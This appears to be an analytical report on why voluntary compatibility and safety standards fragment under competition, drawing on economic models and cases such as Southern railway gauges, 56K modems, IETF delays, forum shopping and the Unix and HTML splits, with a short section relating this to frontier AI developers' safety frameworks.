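# Why Voluntary Interoperability and Safety Standards Fragment Under Competitive Pressure

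## Compatibility standards, safety standards and the ways they come apart

Competing firms and states often agree to follow common technical rules that no law requires them to keep. Some of these agreements have lasted more than a century. Others have split into rival versions, lost their most important members, or stayed formally in force while their requirements shrank. Since 2023, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems have made similar agreements and promises about safety, and it is not obvious how these will turn out. The older cases can help, but people use the word "standard" for several different things, and standards can fail in more than one way.

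### Voluntary standards and the bodies that write them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards bodies from some 164 countries. ISO's *Consumers and Standards* formally defines a standard as a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. This definition does not specify whether compliance is mandatory. For trade law, the World Trade Organization's definition, reprinted in the Standards Alliance's *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), limits standards to documents "with which compliance is not mandatory" and classes documents that producers must obey as technical regulations. A voluntary standard is therefore a standard in the trade-law sense. The same text can be voluntary in one country and compulsory in another. ISO notes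 that toy makers in many places follow safety standards by choice, while compliance is compulsory in Albania and Malaysia.

A standards body is an organisation in which firms or states agree on specifications, usually by consensus and without power to enforce them. Consensus does not require unanimity. ISO defines it as general agreement in which no important interested group sustains its opposition on a matter of substance. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate over the internet. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) says that the IETF does not try to mandate or police the use of its standards. The IETF asks only that anyone who claims to follow a standard do what the document describes.

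Compatibility standards let products from different makers work together. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) gives the example of thread sizes for nuts and bolts. Another example is the specifications that let a bank card work in machines abroad. Safety standards are rules on testing, safeguards or restraint that limit harm, whether or not the products work together, such as the rule that a baby's toy should have no sharp edges.

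A company that violates a compatibility standard soon suffers for it, but one that violates a safety standard may not. If a bank issues cards that don't meet the specification, machines reject them and customers complain almost at once. A toy with a sharp edge still works as a toy and may be cheaper to make, and any harm falls on a child rather than the manufacturer.

### Network effects

Compatibility standards owe much of their strength to network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use compatible products. The telephone is the usual example. A network of ten telephones allows 45 different pairs of people to talk, so two separate networks of ten allow 90. Connecting the two networks raises the total to 190 without anyone buying a new telephone. Network effects can also be indirect. Game developers prefer to write for the console that most players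 own, and players prefer the console with the most games.

In simple economic models, strong network effects "tip" a market towards one standard, since each new user has a reason to join the largest group. Real markets often do not tip. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2016) cites, as one example, American long-distance telephony between 1894 and 1910, when AT&T refused to connect its lines to independent local exchanges. A joined network would have made everybody's telephone more useful, but AT&T had the larger network and presumably thought it would lose that advantage by sharing.

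### Fragmentation, forking and splintering

We therefore cannot tell from network effects whether the parties want compatibility, or on whose terms. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019), a revised version of the same paper, bases its classification on these two questions. In the model, two firms each have their own technology. A firm gains *b* if it uses its own technology, perhaps because it owns the patents or has a head start in making the product, and a further *c* if both firms use the same technology, whichever that is.

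**Fragmentation**, in the narrow sense, happens when both firms want a common standard but disagree about which one. Here *c* is positive for both firms and larger than *b*. Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 3. If both firms adopt the first firm's technology, the first firm gets 4 and the second gets 3. If each keeps its own, both get 1. Either common standard is better for both firms than a split, but each firm prefers its own technology as the standard, so each has a reason to hold out in the hope that its rival will yield.

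The model has an equilibrium in which both firms gamble in this way, each choosing its own technology with probability (*b* + *c*)/2*c*. With the figures above, that probability is two-thirds, and the firms fail to match five-ninths of the time. Each firm's expected payoff is 2, less than the 3 that the losing firm would have got by giving way at the start. If *b* rises to 2, the chance of a mismatch rises to about 72 per cent. A larger private stake in one's own design makes a mismatch more likely, even though both firms still want to avoid it.

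In 1997, two incompatible standards competed for faster modems, the devices that once connected home computers to the internet over telephone lines. US Robotics sold modems that used X2, while Rockwell, with Motorola and Lucent, backed K56Flex. An internet provider needed separate equipment for each, and a customer whose modem did not match the provider's equipment fell back to the old speed. By October just over half of providers had upgraded, but none of the largest had. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations body, announced consensus on a blend of the two designs in February 1998, and sales were strong after it approved the standard that September. US Robotics accepted the compromise even though it had been ahead in the market. Simcoe and Watson report one explanation, which is that its early lead had won it a large share of the intellectual property in the joint standard,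 perhaps all it had expected to gain.

**Forking** is a deliberate departure from a shared standard by a party that does not want full compatibility. In the model, *c* is positive for one firm and negative for the other, typically because compatibility would expose an established firm to more competition. If both firms care more about their own technology than about compatibility, each keeps its own technology and the fork is stable. If they care more about compatibility, the fork is contested, with one firm repeatedly trying to connect and the other changing its product to prevent it. A compromise over design will not end this dispute, because the firms disagree about whether their products should be compatible at all. Ending it requires a change in their incentives, such as a court order or a new competitor.

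To an outsider, a firm that dislikes a particular standard can look much like one that dislikes compatibility itself. Simcoe and Watson suggest checking whether the firm abandons its own preferred technology whenever a rival matches it. This requires observing the firm over time, and even then the categories are hard to separate. Their paper lists two branches of the Unix operating system as a stable fork but also presents the history of Unix as a case study of fragmentation.

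Simcoe and Watson define **splintering** differently in the two versions of their paper. In the 2016 draft, they call a market splintered whenever its main products remain incompatible for a long time, whatever the cause. In the 2019 version, they use the word for the excess variety that arises when many parties choose independently. Early American car-part makers, for example, each assembled parts to their own specifications, and tyre makers had to fit many different wheels. This report uses the 2016 definition from here on because it is more useful for comparing cases. Splintering in this sense is an outcome that both fragmentation and forking can produce. American railways splintered when companies built lines to different track widths, and they remained incompatible until the southern companies changed gauge in 1886.

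"Fragmentation" needs a wider sense too. Used without qualification below, it covers any process by which one shared standard becomes several, or none.

### Non-adoption and dilution

The economists' categories all concern products that could work together. Safety rules come apart in two further ways, both of them quieter.

One form of fragmentation is non-adoption, where some parties adopt a standard and others never do, so it binds only those willing to follow it. Firms can also decline a compatibility standard, but network effects then work against them because they cut themselves off from other firms' customers. A toy maker that ignores a safety standard loses no such connection, though it may lose sales if parents notice that its toys lack a certification mark.

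The other is dilution, which means weakening what a standard requires while keeping its name and signatories. For example, a committee could change "no sharp edges" to "no edges likely to cause serious injury" under the same title. No one would have resigned or started a rival standard, and every manufacturer could truthfully say that it complies. A single company can also dilute its own promises, and several AI developers have weakened earlier pledges to pause development. A bank card standard is hard to dilute because old machines would reject the new cards. But people will notice that a safety rule has been diluted only if they compare the old and new texts or inspect the products. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of whether a safety standard has been weakened.

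### When a split does no harm

A split between standards can be useful when people need different things. The many formats for digital images survive because some compress better and others preserve more detail. Bluetooth was a candidate for home networking but lost to Wi-Fi; as Farrell and Simcoe point out, it was then used in headsets and keyboards instead. A split can also preserve competition, and users may prefer two incompatible products to one standard that a monopolist owns.

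A standard that everyone shares is not always a good one. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Some economists think its layout is inferior and survived because typists had already learned it. Others dispute the evidence and expect markets to move to a better technology whenever the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Farrell and Simcoe leave the question open because it is hard to run an experiment that gives worse products a head start at random.

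Simcoe and Watson's 2016 draft lists some signs of a "good fork". Forking is more useful when nobody yet knows which design will work best, and it does less harm when network effects are weak or when converters can restore compatibility later. A good fork adds features without trying to break compatibility with other products, and it gives later users access to those features. Google funded the research while facing disputes both for forking other people's software and for restricting forks of its own. The list still seems sensible, and Simcoe and Watson do not use it to defend forking in general. They also concede that their cases are not a representative sample, which means they cannot show how often splits do harm.

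Some of these arguments also apply to safety. The Standards Alliance observes that countries prone to earthquakes may reasonably want stricter rules for building materials, and a new field may learn more from several competing test methods than from an early agreement on a bad one. The argument from users' choice applies less well, because someone who picks an unusual image format bears most of the inconvenience, but when a firm picks a weaker safety rule, much of the risk may fall on people who had no part in the choice.

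### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains some of the most capable AI models. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

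A threshold might, for example, be the point at which a model could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give such help, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework that year. Most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

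These frameworks are safety standards in the sense used here, but each company writes its own, though the documents may closely resemble one another. A toy maker that wants a weaker rule has to persuade a committee that includes its competitors, whereas a company can weaken its own framework by publishing a new version, unless a law or some outside commitment prevents it. Network effects don't hold the frameworks together either, because one company's model works no worse when a rival's model has weaker safeguards.

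Which observable features distinguish agreements that last from those that do not? Here, an agreement lasts if the parties who matter still belong to it and its original requirements still apply to them when compliance is burdensome. A feature is observable if an outsider can check it before the agreement fails. A lack of real commitment does not qualify, because it usually becomes clear only after the parties have left.

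## Why incompatible standards can be a stable outcome

Three companies that all want a common standard can end up with three different ones, even if none of them makes a mistake. Simcoe and Watson show this with a game in which three players, Red, Green and Blue, each choose one of three standards. Each player is named after the standard it prefers. A player earns $2 for every player using its chosen standard, including itself, and $3 more if that standard is its favourite.

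| Outcome | Red earns | Green earns | Blue earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player uses its own standard | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Green joins Red, and Blue stays apart | $7 | $4 | $5 |
| All three use the red standard | $9 | $6 | $6 |

All three players earn more with a common standard (bottom row) than with three separate ones (top row), but no player can bring about a common standard alone. If only Green switches, the result is the middle row, and Green loses a dollar. Similarly, if all three use the red standard and Blue goes back to its own, the result is again the middle row, and Blue's earnings fall from $6 to $5. Both the three-way split and the common standard are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs.

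If Green alone switched, the three players' total earnings would rise from $15 to $16. Red would gain $2, but Green would lose $1, so Green has no reason to switch.

The same reasoning works for any number of players. Let *n* be the number of players, *v* the benefit from each user of the chosen standard, and *b* the private bonus for using one's own favourite. If every player uses its own favourite, each earns *v* + *b*, and a player who switches to another's standard earns 2*v*, so the split is stable when *b* is at least *v*. This condition doesn't depend on *n* because a player who switches alone gains only one partner. Under a common standard, a player who gave up its favourite earns *nv* and would earn *v* + *b* by going back to it, so the common standard is stable when (*n* − 1)*v* is at least *b*.

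Both conditions hold whenever *b* lies between *v* and (*n* − 1)*v*. In Simcoe and Watson's example, that range is $2 to $4, which includes the $3 bonus. With only two players, the range shrinks to a single point, so the two firms in the previous section could fail to coordinate only by gambling on what the other would do. With a hundred players, the range is $2 to $198, so a $3 bonus would be enough to keep every player at $5, even though a common standard would pay each of them at least $200. A large potential gain is therefore poor evidence that the parties will agree.

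However, a split like this can survive any one player switching alone and still collapse when a small group, rather than all hundred players, switches together. If three players agree to use one player's favourite, each will earn at least $6, and a fourth who joins them will earn $8.

### Moving first, paying and converting

A single player might end the split by publicly committing to its favourite. Simcoe and Watson argue that the others should follow, since $6 is better than $5, but this depends on the order of moves. Suppose Red commits, and Green and Blue then choose simultaneously. If Green expects Blue to stay with blue, Green earns $4 by following Red and $5 by staying put. Blue can reason the same way, and the split survives. The problem disappears if Green chooses before Blue, because Green can follow Red knowing that Blue will then earn $6 by following and $5 by staying put.

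Red could also pay Green to switch. A payment of $1.01 raises Green's earnings in the middle row to $5.01, just above what it gets by staying apart. Blue then follows without payment, and Red keeps $7.99 of its $9. Simcoe and Watson call switching a dominant strategy for Green, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. This is slightly too strong, because Green would earn $7 by staying with the green standard if Blue chose it too. But while Red uses red, Blue has no reason to choose green, which would earn it $4 instead of $5.

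Rivals rarely pay each other cash. Firms and standards bodies more often offer other benefits, such as free software tools, or cheap patent licenses for anyone who complies with the standard.

A converter is a device or program that lets users of different standards work together, often imperfectly. Farrell and Simcoe explain that converters are attractive because no party has to bear the whole cost of switching and nobody has to agree on a standard in advance. But a converter can also remove the incentive to agree. Suppose it recovers 30 per cent of the benefit that players lose by using different standards. Each player in the three-way split now earns $6.20. Green and Blue prefer this to the $6 they would earn under the red standard, so the common standard is no longer stable. Yet the three players together earn $18.60, against $21 under a common standard. In this example, a converter would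 have to recover half of the lost benefit for the split to be as good for the group as a common standard.

### Users who wait, and committees against markets

Customers can also prolong a split between standards. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 how users may put off buying a new technology because they fear choosing the losing version. Simcoe and Watson call the result "excess momentum" for the old technology, though economists more often call it excess inertia.

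Buyers can be better off waiting to see which standard wins. Suppose a device costs $100 and is worth $150 if its standard wins and nothing if it loses. At even odds, somebody who buys now loses $25 on average, while somebody who waits can buy the winner and gain $50. But sales determine which standard wins, so if most people wait, there may never be a winner.

Quadraphonic sound, which used four audio channels instead of stereo's two, may have failed for this reason. In the early 1970s CBS, JVC and RCA each sponsored a different version. Few recordings came out for any of them, listeners were slow to buy, and stereo remained the norm. The prospect of a rival can have a milder effect. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the announcement of DIVX, a competing disc format, slowed DVD adoption for a time.

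In 1988, Farrell and Saloner compared two ways of settling on a standard. In a market, each firm can commit to its own technology at any moment. A firm that commits alone wins, because its rival then does better to follow. If both commit at once, they are stuck with incompatible products. In a committee, nobody launches a product while talks continue, and each side waits for the other to give way. In their model, committees are more likely than markets to reach a common standard, but they take longer.

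They also considered a mixed approach, in which firms negotiate but remain free to go to market. The threat of a launch speeds up the talks, and the talks make a simultaneous launch less likely. Farrell and Simcoe find similar thinking in the IETF's informal motto, "rough consensus and running code", but they are cautious because there is very little data on which route firms take or how the routes affect one another. Delay inside a committee is a separate problem, and it can be bad enough to drive members out.

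### Railway gauges

The builders of the first American railways did not expect them to form a national network. According to Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, each company's chief engineer chose the gauge, or width of track, and builders used four gauges in the 1830s alone. By the 1860s, American railways had at least 23 gauges. But new lines tended to copy their neighbours, which divided the country into nine regions, each with a different main gauge from the regions next to it.

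The three-player game is too simple for railways because it treats every other user as equally valuable, whereas a railway gains most from matching the lines it connects with. A company deep inside a region already matched its neighbours. The disruption from incompatibility occurred at the borders between regions, where each change of gauge in the 1850s held up through freight for a full day.

By the 1870s, railway workers could move cars between tracks of different widths by lifting each car off its wheels with a steam hoist and rolling a set of a different width underneath. The mismatched cars had to travel slowly, damaged the track and sometimes tipped over on curves. In 1885 one Southern company, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent about $33,000 on these transfers, a fifth of its net income, not counting the cost of delays and lost business.

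By then most of the country had settled on a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, but the South still used 5 feet. Gross explains the deadlock with a model of two connecting railways, one at the South's northern border and the other further inland. If the border railway converts alone, the break in gauge just moves down the line, and the railway's savings don't cover the cost. If the inland railway converts alone, freight has to cross two breaks instead of one, and both companies lose. If they convert together, both gain. So, as in the three-player game, either all the railways convert or none do.

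A railway with enough traffic of its own could convert before the others, and two lines between the Midwest and the South did so in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors. The rest of the South converted together through a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which freight companies had formed in 1875 to end a series of price wars. Its members discussed the gauge problem at their convention in July 1885, and in February 1886 they committed to a conversion date. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was half an inch wider than the national one, but trains could use both. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 per cent in 1885 to 92 per cent in 1887.

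The cartel did two things the separate companies could not easily have done. It assured reluctant railways in the deep South that all their neighbours would change gauge, which Simcoe and Watson think was the only way to get them to convert. It also let the companies keep the savings from conversion, which cost at least $1.2 million in 1886 dollars. In Gross's model, railways that compete freely on the same route have to pass their savings on to customers, so they can never recover that cost.

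Freight traffic after the change broadly fits this account. Gross used the cartel's records for 52 routes from northern ports into the South, covering three years before the change and four years after it. On the shortest quarter of the routes, where a fixed delay mattered most, the railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 per cent and the steamships' share fell. On the longest quarter, the railways' share fell from 23 to 19 per cent, which may have been chance. Total shipments grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. The cartel changed very few of its prices, and those went up slightly.

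Investors seem to have expected the railways at the border to do best. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, a large railway with lines across the border, had gained 17 percentage points more than their usual relationship with other railway shares would predict. Shares in interior railways had no such extra gain.

It is harder to say what customers would have gained without the cartel. *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2016) estimated in its September 2016 draft that competition would have cut rail freight rates by 27 per cent and raised shipments by 21 per cent. Gross lowered these figures to 10 and 9 per cent in July 2017. The 2019 version argues from theory that competition would have increased shipments by more, but gives no estimate in its main text. Simcoe and Watson's 2016 paper repeats the larger numbers. The direction of the effect seems plausible, but the size is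 uncertain.

These estimates also assume that the South would have converted without a cartel, which it might have done eventually. Regions with three other gauges had already switched by the early 1880s, and Gross accepts that the South could have followed more slowly and in smaller steps. The cartel is most useful for explaining how so many companies changed on the same two days.

Asian governments have had less success. After more than fifty years of negotiation, seventeen countries agreed in 2006 to link their railways into a single network, but they did not agree on a gauge. A decade later the network still had at least five gauges.

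### 56K modems

The contest between the X2 and K56Flex modem standards ended much sooner. Both designs raised the top speed of a home connection from 33 to 56 kilobits per second. Within six months of their launch in early 1997, they were similar in price and quality, so buyers had little reason to prefer one over the other, except a guess about which would win.

The makers had stronger preferences. Rockwell had dominated the previous generation of modems, and the companies that licensed its chip technology held more than 80 per cent of the market. The largest of them, US Robotics, sponsored X2, and a victory for X2 would have freed the company from depending on a competitor's technology. In the terms of the game, each side had a large private bonus at stake.

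When two incompatible modem standards competed, the big internet providers, including AOL and AT&T, bought neither type of modem. *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003) models this stalemate, with firms spreading themselves across two standards and consumers delaying adoption of either. With only one standard in the model, everyone adopts at once. Modem sales increased after the industry settled on a single design, as the model would predict, but one episode cannot rule out other reasons for the timing.

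Small internet providers made the split worse. A study by Augereau, Rysman and Greenstein (2006), summarised by Simcoe and Watson, found that providers competing in the same area tended to split about evenly between the standards. They appear to have done this on purpose. Modems needed matching equipment to reach full speed, so a provider that chose a different standard from its neighbour faced less direct competition. Customers would have gained from a common standard, but the providers had a reason to avoid one.

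The International Telecommunication Union had expected to need two years to agree on a standard, but it reached a compromise, V.90, in 1998, faster than it had developed any previous standard. Although the union could not force anyone to use V.90, both camps had always expected to adopt whatever it chose, and slow sales gave them a reason to hurry.

The terms of the settlement also made it easier to give way. V.90 did not work directly with either of the older designs, but owners of X2 or K56Flex modems could make them compatible by installing new software. US Robotics held a large share of the intellectual property in V.90, which worked for the company much like the side payment from Red to Green.

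The modem makers reached agreement within about a year of launching their products, while the railways took decades. One likely reason is that updating software costs far less than moving a rail. But the modem contest had only two main camps, while the South had many separate railways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of switching costs from that of the number of parties.

### Comparing the shared benefit with the private stakes

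The key factor is the size of the shared benefit of a common standard relative to each party's private stake in its own version. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that when the private stakes are close to zero, the parties can often settle on a standard by meeting. As the stakes grow, each party pushes harder for its preferred version.

An outsider can estimate much of what each party would gain or lose from a common standard before any agreement fails. Patents show who would collect royalties from each proposal. Company accounts may show how much equipment a firm would have to replace, and product announcements show who has a head start. The shared benefit is usually harder to measure, although the railways' accounts recorded part of what incompatibility cost them. An outsider has to compare gains and losses for each party separately, because an average would have hidden how little the railways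 in the deep South had to gain from a change that was good for the region.

If private stakes are larger than what a party would gain from matching all the others, a common standard will not last without outside pressure. If private stakes are smaller than the gain from matching even one other party, a complete split will not last. In the wide range between, either outcome can persist, and which one does depends less on how the stakes compare with the gains than on whether someone can move first, pay the others or assure them that everyone will move together.

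When *v* is zero, a party gains nothing from matching the others, so any private advantage from using a different standard is enough to make it abandon a common one. AI developers' safety frameworks are close to this case because they have no network effects.

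## How standards bodies lose members to delay and rival forums

In a standards body that works by consensus, any important member can hold up a decision. A member with patents, finished products or customers tied to one proposal may gain by blocking the others. Members who tire of waiting can take their proposal to another body or start a new one. Economists have measured the delay fairly well, but departures are harder to study, and much of the evidence about them comes from individual cases.

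### Why members hold out

Firms can often settle disputes with money, but standards bodies discourage this. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) explains why. Customers seldom take part in the talks, so payments between competitors could break antitrust law. A firm might also submit a weak proposal just to be paid for withdrawing it. Members could instead trade support across several standards, but a firm that has got what it wanted may not return the favour. Compromising on the design often helps, and many standards allow options specific to one manufacturer. But sometimes members have to choose one proposal and reject the rest.

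Taking part is also expensive. Farrell and Simcoe cite one estimate of $50,000 a year for each body that a medium-sized or large company joins. The companies most willing to pay have a strong interest in a particular result, so participants are likely to be harder to reconcile than the industry as a whole. In 1991 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes standards for electrical equipment, took an average of 87 months to develop one.

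### Consensus as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe model this kind of deadlock as a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by waiting and the contest lasts until one gives up. Each of two firms knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. Neither firm earns anything until they agree. Both then earn an amount proportional to the quality of the winning proposal, but the winner gets a larger share.

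A firm with a poor proposal would earn little even if it won, so it concedes earlier than a firm with a good one, and the better proposal wins. A committee that seems stalled may therefore be finding out which proposal is better.

The model also gives the time a firm waits before conceding. Let *v* be the firms' "vested interest", the difference between the winner's and loser's shares divided by the loser's share. Let *r* be the yearly rate at which the firms discount future earnings. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a firm whose proposal has quality *q* concedes after −(*v*/*r*) ln(1 − *q*²) years.

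Suppose the winner gets one and a half times as much as the loser, so that *v* is 0.5, and *r* is 10 per cent. A firm with a proposal of quality 0.5 holds out for 1.4 years, and a firm with one of quality 0.9 holds out for 8.3 years. The contest ends when the firm with the weaker proposal gives up, so delays are longest when both proposals are good and the choice between them matters little. A committee choosing between proposals of quality 0.5 and 0.9 gets a much better standard after 1.4 years, while one choosing between 0.9 and 0.95 waits 8.3 years for an improvement of about 6 per cent.

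A committee could avoid the wait by tossing a coin at the start, but it would often choose the worse proposal. The table compares the two methods by the average quality of the chosen proposal, discounted for any delay, under the same assumption about quality.

| Winner's share relative to loser's | Waiting for one side to concede | Tossing a coin at once |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 times | 0.59 | 0.50 |
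| 2 times | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The coin toss is the better method when the winner gets more than about 2.4 times as much as the loser. The discount rate doesn't affect this result, because impatient firms lose more from each year of waiting but also concede sooner.

Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral member who knows nothing about the proposals can sometimes improve on both methods. This member gives firms with weak proposals time to drop out, then chooses at random. A government deadline or a large customer could have the same effect. Firms might agree to such a rule before they know how good their proposals are, but a firm that knows it has a strong one would probably object.

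The model may make committees look better than they are, because a firm can hold out for reasons other than the quality of its design. Small firms often need a standard more urgently than large ones, so a large firm could outlast a small one and win with a worse design. The model also assumes that neither firm can leave the committee.

### The slowdown at the Internet Engineering Task Force

The best measurements of delay come from the IETF. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers, and commercial use of the internet was restricted until 1991. Companies then joined in large numbers, and the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. Some companies brought their commercial disputes with them. Microsoft and AOL, for example, submitted rival proposals for instant messaging while competing for that market.

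*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010 working paper; final version 2012) examined whether this change slowed the IETF down. The IETF's committees received 3,521 draft proposals between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. Drafts that became standards took 774 days on average. The average rose from 490 days for drafts submitted in 1993 to 1,002 for those from 2001, then fell to 703 for those from 2003.

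Simcoe measured commercial conflict in each committee by the percentage of email domains on its subscriber list that belonged to dot-com or dot-net organisations in the year before a draft arrived. He calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. It is based on the assumption that a committee full of companies has more money at stake than one full of academics.

Companies may join the committees with the hardest technical problems, so a link between their participation and delay would be weak evidence that they cause it. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental papers, which go through the same review but carry no endorsement. A hard subject or a slow chair should delay both types of document, but only a standard creates commercial winners and losers.

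Each additional percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a slowdown of nearly eight months. Comparing documents within the same committee gives a smaller estimate of 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months in total. Allowing for drafts that switched from one type to the other gives a larger estimate of 12.3 days per point, or about a year, but with a wide margin of error.

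As Simcoe's explanation would predict, the effect on delays was strongest for protocols close to the user's applications, where companies were developing new products. It was weak or absent for the basic protocols that route data, most of which were in place before the companies arrived.

The comparison assumes that nobody fights over documents without an endorsement, which is probably not quite true, since authors sometimes moved a contested proposal to the informational series to get it published. One draft went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before ending up there. Such cases would tend to hide some of the conflict, so the real slowdown may have been larger.

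Some delay is also worthwhile, because designs improve as engineers work on them. In Simcoe's model, members can make concessions to each other, such as cheaper patent licences. The committee waits too long only if members disagree about who should gain and the giver loses more from a concession than the receiver gains. In most of his estimates, proposals with an author from a university or non-profit took three to six months longer. Simcoe thinks this may be because these authors had less to trade.

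People kept submitting work to the IETF despite the slowdown. The number of new drafts in Simcoe's sample rose from 58 in 1993 to 303 in 2003. He notes that the IETF had very few competitors in writing internet standards. Delay can make members want to leave, but they also need another forum that does the same work.

### Choosing a friendlier forum

Firms usually have many other forums to choose from. Gandal and Régibeau (2014), in *SSOs*, counted 885 standards bodies on one list in October 2013, including 260 that dealt with interoperability. Economists call it forum shopping when a firm chooses or founds the body most likely to approve what it already wants.

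A firm can sometimes gain more by taking its proposal to a stricter standards body than to the most lenient one. Lerner and Tirole (2006) explain why in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. If a body approves everything, its approval gives users no information, and they may ignore it. A stricter body is more likely to reject the proposal but also more likely to persuade users if it approves.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, use a simple version of the model in which a user's benefit from a new standard is *a* + *b* + *c*. Here *a* is the appeal everybody can see, *b* is hidden quality, and *c* is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes, such as free patent licences. The sponsor first chooses a standards body and a level of concessions. The body then learns *b* and decides whether to approve the standard. Finally, users adopt the standard if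 they expect to benefit.

Suppose a proposal's hidden quality, *b*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10. If *a* is −2 and the sponsor makes no concessions, users will adopt the standard only if the average hidden quality of approved proposals is at least 2. A body that rejects every proposal with *b* below −6 brings the average to exactly 2, and the sponsor has an 80 per cent chance of approval. If the body rejected nothing, users would expect to lose 2 and would not adopt the standard, so approval would be useless to the sponsor.

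A sponsor with a weaker technology needs a stricter body. If *a* is −6, the body has to reject everything below 2, and the chance of approval falls to 40 per cent. A concession worth 2 to users would raise that chance to 60 per cent, so the sponsor gains if the concession costs less than a third of its profit. For the stronger technology, the same concession raises the chance from 80 to 100 per cent, so the sponsor gains only if it costs less than a fifth of its profit. Sponsors with attractive technologies should therefore choose friendly bodies and concede little, while sponsors with weaker ones should choose strict bodies and concede more.

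Chiao and colleagues tested this on 59 standards bodies, mostly in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body from 0 to 4 for friendliness to sponsors, with one point each for being a special interest group, admitting only companies, deciding by simple majority, and having been founded after 1995. A second score, from 0 to 2, measured the concessions a body required, based on its rules for licensing patents and settling disputes.

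The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to ask less of sponsors. Bodies that required free patent licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, against 1.6 for the others. The pattern was clearer among bodies with many competitors in the same technical field. This also fits the model, because a sponsor with few bodies to choose from may not find one that suits it.

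These results are consistent with forum shopping, but they don't show any firm moving from one body to another. Chiao and colleagues compared the rules of bodies at roughly one point in time, and all the bodies in their sample had survived. Only about five of the bodies, or roughly 9 per cent, required free licences, so that comparison depends on very few cases. The researchers also had no good way to measure how easily a sponsor could found a new body.

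*The Technical Standardization Ecosystem and Institutional Decision Making* (Baron, Contreras and colleagues, 2020) argues that models of forum shopping make leaving a standards body look too easy. Moving work to another body is often too expensive for firms, and they can try to change the rules of a body they already belong to. IETF members did something similar in 1992, when the Internet Architecture Board, a small committee that oversaw the IETF's work, proposed basing the next version of the Internet Protocol on technology from a rival project. Members objected strongly but stayed. The board backed down, and the IETF changed how it chose its leaders.

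### Four contests between forums

ISO started the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) project in 1977 to let computers from any maker communicate. Telephone companies, computer makers and governments wanted different designs, and ISO's committees often settled disputes by including more than one. The part of OSI that managed connections between computers came in five versions. Meanwhile, researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed rival protocols, TCP/IP, and switched their network to them in January 1983. They already had users and working software, so they had little reason to wait for ISO.

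Several governments backed OSI, and from 1990 the United States told federal agencies to buy products that supported it. But TCP/IP was already available, and universities could get it cheaply with a popular version of the Unix operating system. Simcoe describes TCP/IP as the de facto standard for computer networking by the early 1990s. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995. Users had settled the contest by choosing the protocols that worked, without an agreement between the two sides.

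**The Unix wars.** AT&T owned Unix and licensed it to other computer makers, many of which sold their own versions. In 1987 AT&T and Sun Microsystems agreed to develop a unified version, and AT&T soon announced plans to buy a stake in Sun. Other makers feared that Sun would get new versions before they did. In May 1988 seven of them, including IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment, founded the Open Software Foundation to develop an alternative. AT&T, Sun and their allies responded later that year by founding Unix International.

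For about five years, each group promoted its own version as the open standard. They seem to have reunited mainly because Microsoft was about to release Windows NT, an operating system aimed at the same business customers. In March 1993 Sun, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other suppliers agreed on common programming interfaces and a common desktop. AT&T sold its Unix business to Novell that year, and Novell passed the trademark to X/Open, a body that neither side controlled. Unix International merged into a reorganised Open Software Foundation in 1994, but the companies went on selling different versions of Unix.

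The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintained HTML, the language used to write web pages. By 2004 the W3C was concentrating on a stricter successor that would not have worked with many existing pages. At a W3C workshop that June, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead. Most participants voted against the proposal. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple started a separate group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG).

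The new group, WHATWG, had little more than a website and an email list, but its members made web browsers, and a version of HTML that browsers ignored was of little use. In 2007 the W3C adopted WHATWG's draft as the basis for its own work, and it later abandoned the stricter language. The two bodies cooperated for several years but then disagreed about how to publish the result. The W3C wanted fixed editions, while WHATWG preferred a single, continuously updated text. From 2012 they maintained separate versions, which gradually diverged.

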